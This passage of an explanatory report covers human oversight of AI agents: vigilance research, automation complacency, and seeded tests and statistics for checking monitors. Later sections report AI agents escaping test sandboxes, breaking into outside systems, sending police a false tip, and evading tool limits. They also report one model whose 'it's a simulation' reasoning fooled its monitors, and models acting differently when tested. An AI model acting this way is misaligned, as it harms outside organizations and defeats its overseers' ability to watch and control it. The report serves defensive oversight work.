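People also detect fewer signals when harmless events go by faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. They do worse when events arrive at irregular intervals too, because they can't rest their attention in between. In a scrolling log of agents' actions, events arrive both quickly and irregularly.

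The evidence is less clear when one person watches several displays. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, with six to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, but people missed many signals throughout. A supervisor whose performance doesn't get worse during a shift may have been missing problems from the start.

Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), which reviews 75 years of experiments, traces the disagreement to 1963. That year, one pair of researchers concluded that people start to demand stronger evidence before they report a signal. Another pair found that people become less able to tell a signal from a harmless event. People may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations because someone who looks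 away reports fewer real signals and raises fewer false alarms.

Demanding stronger evidence before reporting a signal might be reasonable. People often start an experiment expecting more signals than they get, and become more cautious about reporting them as they learn how rare they are. A supervisor who has become too cautious might need a reminder of how serious a miss can be, while one who has stopped looking needs a break. But Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline.

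### Systems that rarely fail

Mackworth's watchers had no automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied what happens when most of the monitoring is automated. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand. An automated monitor looked for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those it missed. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

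After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose monitor varied in reliability. The constant group included people with a consistently poor monitor, so constant reliability seems to have made people check less, even when it was low. When participants had no other tasks, they caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

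That last result is a problem for exception-first monitoring, which is meant to free people for other work. A supervisor who answers email while the agents run is in the same position as the participants who had to steer and manage fuel, while one who sets aside ten minutes only for checking is closer to those who caught failures efficiently.

The monitor in this experiment failed far more often than most real systems do. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used a more realistic test, with only one failure in a half-hour session. Many participants who had other tasks missed it, and they were more likely to miss it if it occurred in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. So a supervisor may overlook the first failure even on the first day, before months of good performance have made them complacent.

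Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute complacency mainly to where people direct their attention. When several tasks compete, people move attention away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. The machine usually works, so nothing bad happens and they learn that they can skip the check. This resembles the problem Dekker and Woods described for air traffic controllers, who never find out whether an early intervention was necessary.

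The same shift of attention contributes to automation bias, in which people let a machine's output replace their own checks. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second reviewer may not help if both reviewers assume that no alert means nothing is wrong.

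### When it makes sense to check rarely

In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. A person can look at only one thing at a time, and a reliable system deserves less attention than an unreliable one. So even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often the person should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

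A small example shows how to find the best schedule. Suppose an agent develops a silent fault once every 100 hours on average, and every hour that the fault goes unnoticed adds 40 minutes of repair work. A check takes five minutes and always finds the fault. Since a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, it lasts on average for half the interval. If the checks are T hours apart, the average cost in minutes per hour is:

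cost = 5 ÷ T + (40 ÷ 100) × T ÷ 2

The first part is the time spent checking and the second is the repair work. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens here when T is five hours:

| Time between checks | Checking, minutes per hour | Repairs, minutes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 hours | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

By this standard, checking every 20 hours is complacent and checking every hour is too suspicious. Checking every five hours is best, but each fault still runs for two and a half hours on average before the person finds it. If a fault did all its damage in ten minutes, someone on this schedule would nearly always be too late, and it would be unfair to blame them.

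The best interval between checks grows more slowly than the agent's reliability. If the agent became four times as reliable, developing a fault only once every 400 hours, the supervisor should check half as often, every ten hours. Checking only a quarter as often would be too little.

In practice, the supervisor doesn't know how often faults occur. A supervisor who believed they came once every 1,600 hours would be right, given that belief, to check every 20 hours. A quiet spell is weak evidence that faults are rare, since even with one fault every 100 hours on average, there is about a 13 per cent chance of going 200 hours without any. Silent faults make this worse, because a supervisor who rarely checks will find few of them and may take this as proof that few exist. If so, the supervisor's estimate is wrong, and being told to concentrate harder won't correct it.

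Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, came closer to meeting the objection by recording what people checked. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The participants looked at less information than they needed to verify its diagnoses, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked more, but still not completely. The experiment shows that people left themselves open to errors, but not that they should have checked everything, since checking takes time away from other work.

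### When real problems are rare

People are also more likely to miss a target that seldom appears, even when they are looking straight at the display. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), participants searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did.

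Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people give up sooner on displays where they find nothing and become stricter about reporting a target. They therefore find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Some misses are hasty answers that people correct if given the chance, but they still miss many rare targets in more complicated images.

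A particular kind of problem can be much rarer than problems in general. About 0.5 per cent of mammograms show cancer, but one marker of possible cancer, distorted breast tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05 per cent. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied such cases using data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game supplied data from about 200 million trials, and players seemed to give low priority to the items that appeared least often. The players had less at stake than radiologists, but no laboratory could run enough trials to study items this rare.

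About one in 12 of the actions the firm's detector flags is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all the firm's actions. But among the actions that raised no alert, only one in 9,891 is dangerous. If the supervisor reads 100 of these at random each day, a dangerous one will turn up about once every 99 days. By then the supervisor will have read almost 10,000 harmless actions, and may read the dangerous one as carelessly as the rest.

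Choosing the sample by risk would help. Suppose 500 of each day's unflagged actions delete or publish something, and the one dangerous action that goes unflagged is usually among them. Reading 100 of those 500 a day would turn up a dangerous action about every five days. The supervisor would then see real problems often enough to remember what they look like, but would miss kinds of danger that nobody had thought to include.

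### Faults that pass the checks

An agent's work is much more complex than pictures and dials. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice faults in a coding agent's programs when nothing warns them. Each of 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a silent defect, which the supplied checks missed, and two had a visible failure, which the checks reported. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee a correct program.

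Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. There is no comparable rate for visible failures, because participants couldn't hand in a program until it passed the checks.

Rarity can't explain these misses, since a third of the programs had a silent defect. Nor had most people stopped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required checks, but often it couldn't have revealed the defect. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The 43 misses happened in several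 ways:

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for some other problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the misses, nobody tested anything specific to the task. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, but that check may repeat the agent's mistake. Others lacked the skill to judge the code. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. People who often used agents did no better than those who seldom did.

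A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and one more fix would have doubled the rate. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. The share of participants who fixed each one ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. They treat the result as suggestive. If the effect is real, the best time to check a sample of unflagged work may be just after dealing with a real alert.

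The effect of feedback may have lasted longer. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 28 per cent in those tasks to 51 per cent in the next three. Practice could also explain some of the improvement. One participant who had failed a task without realizing it suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Supervisors at work seldom get such feedback on silent faults.

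The experiment also suggests that confidence and busyness are poor signs of a good reviewer. Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, and their confidence barely fell after the feedback. Those who fixed a defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed one. The first group also took almost twice as long over the task, although some of that time must have gone on the repair.

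Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, provided the answer was compared with the same person's other answers. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Ten of them said they had checked the one they fixed more thoroughly, and one said the opposite. A firm could ask reviewers which of the day's checks they had rushed, and have someone repeat those.

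These were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. People might check more carefully before changing a bank's payment system, but they would also have far more code to understand and wouldn't know that a third of it contained a hidden mistake.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if anything went wrong. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

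The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, including between a vehicle and a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had also programmed the system to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre. The operator heard an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

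The operator had spent much of the drive looking at a phone. The operator looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up only about a second before it. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels roughly 90 metres in those five seconds. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, the operator clearly checked the road too rarely, since no sensible schedule of checks would leave a five-second gap on a public road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

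It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. In autumn 2017 the company had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Nobody can know whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg, and watching a phone is a more deliberate lapse than those psychologists study in laboratories. But a company that asks one person to spend hours watching a machine that usually works should expect some operators to look away, and should check whether they are watching.

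The delay before braking shows how a fix for false alarms can depend on the operator's attention. The delay made some sense if the operator was watching the road and would brake in the meantime, but the operator was looking at a phone, and the delay used up most of the time that was left.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Better-designed shifts might prevent the lapses described so far, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that damage also builds up over months or years, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". People need skill at a job to judge an agent's work, and Bainbridge warned that this skill fades when they stop doing the job themselves. As their judgement weakens, they rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting work because it is fluently written or has passed its tests, which makes them less likely to notice what they are missing.

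Mitchell and colleagues add that agents might learn from poor oversight. Developers often train and evaluate models using signs of users' approval. A tired user may approve a confident summary that a rested one would have questioned. If training counts this as a success, later agents may produce more summaries that are easy to approve and hard to question. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and haven't shown that it happens. Anyone who trains an agent on approvals could test for it by having someone carefully recheck a sample of them.

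The evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more defects, which supports the idea that reviewers need to know the job. But frequent users of agents did about as well as occasional ones, and they might have done worse if overseeing agents quickly damaged people's ability to do the job themselves. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the groups were small and frequent users may have started out as better reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings of reduced connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these don't show that such people become worse at judging an agent's work. Only a study that followed the same supervisors over time could measure how much skill they lose, and how fast.

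Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize and keep track of. The 2026 experiment gives their view some support, since people with more experience of agents were no better at finding defects. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but doubt that these will solve the problem, because reading an explanation critically takes the same judgement that may be declining. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a display that ticked off each requirement had a similar weakness, since people who missed an error were more confident with the ticks than without them.

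### Keeping people engaged

The best-tested remedy is to give the automated task back to the person for a while. It comes from research on adaptive automation, in which tasks move between the person and the machine. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks, such as pilots becoming less able to return to manual control.

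Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested how well people caught an automated system's failures in a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel while the system watched the engines, for three half-hour sessions. All groups caught few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. Then one group watched the engines without the system's help for ten minutes, as did only the people in another group who had been monitoring poorly. After the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more failures than before.

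Giving the task back to people took only ten minutes out of 90, and would take less time overall if only those who needed it got it back. But the experiment followed people for only another 40 minutes. It also can't show whether they improved because they had practised the task or because they had a change from passive monitoring. For a supervisor of coding agents, the equivalent might be to do one of the agents' jobs by hand for half a day each week, or 10 per cent of working time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to preserve people's skills, a longer-term aim that this experiment didn't test.

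Good evidence, including Mackworth's findings, supports breaks as a remedy for declining attention. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Rotating people between tasks should help for the same reason, and Mitchell and colleagues also suggest shifts for long-running jobs. But a new person has to learn what the agents are doing. If that takes 15 minutes, as it could for Bainbridge's plant operators, changing supervisors every half hour would use up half of each turn. Giving the same person short breaks avoids most of this lost time. Problems remain just as rare with breaks or rotation, so neither can remove the effect that Wolfe and colleagues found.

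Another proposal is to make people give a reason before they approve something important. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Such questions could have helped in many of the 29 cases where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a defect after making only general checks or none beyond those required. Someone asked "Which requirement have you not tested?" might have tried a refund. The questions would probably have been less help to the five who produced the right evidence and misread it.

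No one has yet shown that such questions help people supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A supervisor who had to write a reason for every approval would soon start reusing a stock phrase, just as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing them. The questions are more likely to work if they are rare, concern a specific action and require an answer the person can find only by looking, such as the number of customers a change will affect.

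A simpler measure is to give people time when checking is their only job. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants caught failures efficiently when they had nothing else to do, and Mackworth's results suggest keeping such periods short. The firm's supervisor could spend 15 minutes twice a day reading risky actions that raised no alert, with email closed and alerts going to a colleague. Someone also has to tell the supervisor what those checks missed, which usually means planting a few known faults among the real actions.

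## Testing whether the monitoring works

Planting faults takes preparation, so a firm should start with what it can count from its records. The table lists six measures in a sensible order for collecting them.

| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Alerts per person per hour | Count alerts over the whole day and in the busiest hour |
| Precision | Have someone other than the reviewer investigate a sample of alerts and decide which were real problems |
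| Time to respond | Time the gap between a dangerous action and the moment someone stops the agent |
| Detector misses | Read a sample of unflagged actions, plant known faults and search old records |
| Human misses of flagged problems | Plant faults that raise an alert, and recheck a sample of dismissed alerts |
| Errors at handover | Rehearse a takeover and compare what the person believes with what the agent has done |

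The tests are listed roughly from least to most effort, and a bad result on an early test can explain a bad result on a later one. For example, if a reviewer gets 60 alerts an hour, a test of how many dangerous actions they overlook will mostly measure overload. Measuring precision requires a second person to judge the alerts, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses real problems will also record them as false alarms.

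Response time should be measured from the action, not the alert. In September 2026, a configuration error let a model in training at OpenAI reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Measured from the alert, the response time was three minutes, but the model could have been online for 18 minutes before anyone looked. Averages can also mislead. If a reviewer answers 19 alerts in two minutes each and the twentieth in five hours, the average is about 17 minutes, which is far from any of the actual times. The share of alerts answered in time to prevent harm is a more useful measure.

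To test whether a supervisor can take over from an agent, a firm could pause the agent halfway through a job and ask the supervisor what the agent has done, what remains and which steps can't be undone. The firm could then check the answers against the log and time how long the supervisor takes to make a correct first move.

### Figures that look reassuring

Approval rates are easy to collect, but a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same rate. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. The careful reviewer refuses all ten and 20 harmless ones. The careless reviewer refuses 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97 per cent, but the careless reviewer has about a three-in-four chance of approving all ten dangerous requests.

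Override rates have the same weakness, because they don't show whether people were right to dismiss the alerts. If the invented firm used Anthropic's two-stage check, 40 of its 48 daily alerts would be false, so a perfect supervisor would override 83 per cent of them. A supervisor who overrode only 20 per cent would look more diligent but would be treating dozens of harmless actions as dangerous.

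A falling alert count could mean that the agents are behaving better, that someone has raised the threshold, or that some actions no longer reach the detector. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an extreme case of the third cause. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both logging and blocking, so no alerts from this traffic reached a reviewer.

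OpenAI had a similar gap in July 2026, when its agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company's monitors for misbehaviour were not running on those tests. Alert counts therefore need to be reported with the share of all actions that the detector examined.

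### Reading a random sample

To estimate how much the detector misses, someone has to read actions that it didn't flag. The two-stage check misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions, so about 1.7 of the firm's ten a day would be among the 9,952 that raise no alert. A person who read 100 of these at random each day would come across a dangerous one about every 59 days:

9,952 ÷ (1.7 × 100) ≈ 59

At a minute per action, that is 98 hours of reading for each dangerous action found, about twice the 50 hours it takes to repair a miss. Random review is therefore an inefficient way to catch problems, and is mainly useful for estimating how many the monitoring misses. Since the reviewer reads about one in every 100 unflagged actions, each dangerous action found represents about 100 misses. But a single find gives a very rough estimate, because one find in 59 days is compatible with anything from about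 one miss every three weeks to more than nine a day.

Finding nothing is even easier to misread. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how high the true rate could be after a clean result. If the rate is p, the chance that n random reviews all come up clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the firm reviewed 100 unflagged actions a day for a month and found none of the 3,000 dangerous, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of its unflagged actions were dangerous. However, 0.1 per cent of all the agents' actions are dangerous, so the firm would have the same rate with no detector at all. A month of reviews that found nothing dangerous would therefore be barely enough to show that the detector does anything.

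Bringing the limit down to 0.02 per cent, which is close to the true rate, would take 15,000 clean reviews. The reviewer should expect to find two or three dangerous actions in that many, so finding none would be a reason to doubt the reviewer. The rule of three assumes that the reviewer recognizes every dangerous action. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles.

OpenAI gives this work to another model. The company's first layer of monitoring consists of probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Diario TI reports that a random 5 per cent of the traffic the probes don't flag also goes to the next layer, because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. At the invented firm, 5 per cent would be 498 actions a day and would include a missed dangerous action about every 12 days. This takes little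 staff time, but the second model may miss the same things as the detector, so a person should still read some of what it clears.

### Fake bombs in real bags

When real problems are too rare to measure performance, a firm can run a seeded test, inserting a known fault to see whether the detector and the person catch it. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag.

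*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback airport screeners receive. A screener who doesn't respond to a fake threat image within a set time gets a message about the miss. Another message confirms a correct detection. If the screener reports a threat in a bag with no projected image, the system indicates that no image was projected, so staff know the suspicion isn't about a test. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which predates airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

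Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use projection to measure how well screeners detect threats. The results can also show when screeners do worse. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, projection data from airport checkpoints showed detection falling after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners see too few real bombs for anyone to have learned this from them.

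Projection may also make screeners better, but this is harder to establish. Maguire and Dunn included the question in an early test plan for U.S. checked-baggage screening. Frequent targets and immediate feedback could both help, but a high score on fake threats doesn't show that projection improved a screener's performance. To show that, researchers would have to compare these screeners with others who work without projection, and they would need another way to test the second group.

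Fake threats can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that this could undermine the method. When screeners rated a representative sample of projected images, they found visible artefacts in 24 per cent. A screener who learns to spot these will score well without getting better at finding bombs. A firm can check its own seeded faults by mixing them with real ones and asking an experienced reviewer to pick out the fakes.

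Planting faults also changes what people expect. Suppose a reviewer at the firm reads 100 unflagged actions a day, of which about one in every 5,900 is normally dangerous. If the firm planted a dangerous action among them every day, the rate would rise to about one in 100, nearly 60 times as high. People find more targets when targets are more common, so the reviewer would probably do better during the test than without it. The reviewer may also catch more real problems, but only while the planting continues.

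AI agents are also difficult to test because they may behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

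A firm can avoid this problem by testing its monitoring with a recording of a dangerous action instead of tempting a live agent to commit one. The detector and the supervisor then have to recognize the same action regardless of what the agent would have done. The planted command must be kept from running, as it was in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

### What 83 out of 100 means

Suppose the firm plants 100 faults and the detector flags 83. The true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 faults would give a slightly different result. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the range, uses the observed rate p, the number of faults n, and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

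(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

If the detector flags 83 of 100 faults, the range for its true detection rate is roughly 74 to 89 per cent. If a new version flagged 87 of 100, the firm couldn't tell whether it was better. Narrowing the range to about three percentage points either side would take around 600 faults.

Judging individual reviewers takes time for the same reason. A reviewer who sees two planted faults per shift will have seen 40 after 20 shifts. If they catch 33 of them, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 91 per cent, so a month of results is too little for a firm to rank its staff on.

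The range accounts only for chance. It assumes that the planted faults resemble the real ones, which no formula can check. If all 100 planted faults involve deleted files, the result doesn't show how well the monitoring catches leaks of customer records.

### Testing the detector and the person

Suppose the supervisor recognizes 60 of the 83 flagged faults in time to stop them. The detector catches 83 per cent of all faults, the supervisor catches 72 per cent of those flagged, and together they catch 60 per cent of the total. Measuring each separately shows where an improvement would help most. If the detector's rate rose to 95 per cent and the supervisor's stayed the same, they would catch about 69 per cent together. If training raised the supervisor's rate to 95 per cent instead, they would catch about 79 per cent.

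A more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms, which could make the supervisor slower or less careful. Only a test of the detector and supervisor together, with the usual number of alerts and interruptions, would show whether this happens. The test should continue until the agent has stopped, because a supervisor can recognize the danger and then find that the stop command doesn't work.

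A firm can test a detector on its own by replaying recordings of past incidents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists this among the company's methods, along with simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after this incident, so the replay was probably an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

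Replays are more informative when the detector fails. Anthropic tested its monitors on three incidents in which Claude had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. In one, a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Monitors that read this reasoning would have missed that incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the upload as simulated, but they caught the other two. Auto mode's check, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would also have blocked only two of the three, so hiding the explanations doesn't prevent every miss. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

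### Searching old records

Seeded tests contain only the faults someone thought to plant. Old records may contain others, and a new discovery is a good reason to search them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a review, published nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own models' escape. Anthropic found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an organization's systems. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organizations had not noticed, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent has done no harm.

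The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigator, staff found another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

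Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the search, much like a seeded test. But there were only four, so a search that catches half of all incidents would still find them all about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the wider search.

The review later turned up less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the harm minimal. As ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains, the company first searched cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, then extended the search to tests that use real websites,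 its own staff's use of Claude, and training environments with internet access.

One of these cases went undetected for 72 days. On 18 July, while producing example tasks for web pages, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

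Anthropic has since added safeguards, which blocked every reported case in its tests. This shows the safeguards can stop those actions, but not how many new kinds they would catch. The invented firm should add each newly discovered problem to its seeded tests and withhold a few of those tests from the people who tune the detector. It also has to store complete records, because it can't search for something it never logged.

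### What EU law requires

Some firms will have to show that their human oversight works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene and to interpret, override or reverse the system's output. The invented firm's coding agents would probably fall outside these rules, but a firm that has to follow them could use the same tests.

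The requirements don't apply yet. The EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Under the new timetable, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

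*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, offers more practical guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), overseers need the expertise and information to judge a decision, a clear interface, and the authority to overrule the system without fear of repercussions. The summary also lists common beliefs that the guidance rejects, including the belief that systems reliably hand control to people in unusual situations. Most systems can't judge their own limits well enough to do so, which is also a reason for caution about relying on an agent to flag its own exceptions.

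In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) calls for oversight that is clearly defined, documented and proportionate to the risk. The law firm DLA Piper considers the checklist useful outside EU institutions too, because the hard part is turning the legal ideas into a process that people can carry out, prove and improve.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance rules list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can do it. A job title, a stop button and a signed training record would show that oversight exists on paper. Better evidence would include how much time each overseer has per case, the results of seeded tests, and rehearsals in which someone pressed the stop button and the system stopped.

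Awareness of automation bias is particularly hard to demonstrate, even though it is easy to certify, because someone can describe the bias correctly in a training quiz and still accept a wrong recommendation an hour later. To test for it, a firm could insert some wrong recommendations into ordinary work, without letting them take effect, and count how many the overseer accepts. It should also include correct ones, because an overseer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. To show that people can overrule the system without repercussions, the firm could record each time someone did so, including when they were wrong, and how managers responded.

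### Warning signs

Between formal tests, a supervisor can watch for signs like these. Each has more than one possible cause, so the supervisor should do the next check before changing the alerts.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts fall sharply or stop | A broken detector, missing data, a higher threshold or safer agents | Plant a known fault and compare the number of actions examined with the agents' own logs |
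| A reviewer approves nearly everything within seconds | Habit, or requests too routine to need a person | Replace a few requests with dangerous ones that can't run |
| Reviewers dismiss most alerts | Low precision, overload or an unclear policy | Have a second person recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts |
| Responses are slow at certain times | Bursts of related alerts, or too few staff | Count the alerts in the busiest ten minutes and see how many share a cause |
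| Customers find problems before the monitoring does | Detector misses, or alerts that nobody acted on | Look for an alert about the problem, then search old records for similar cases |
| Reviewers catch planted faults but miss real ones | Fakes that are easy to recognize or too unlike real problems | Ask someone to separate the fakes from real cases |
| A person who takes over can't explain what the agent has done | A poor summary, lost skills or too many agents | Rehearse a handover with the full record, then with the usual display |
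| Months of random reviews find nothing | Few misses, too small a sample or an inattentive reviewer | Work out the limit from the rule of three and plant faults in the sample |
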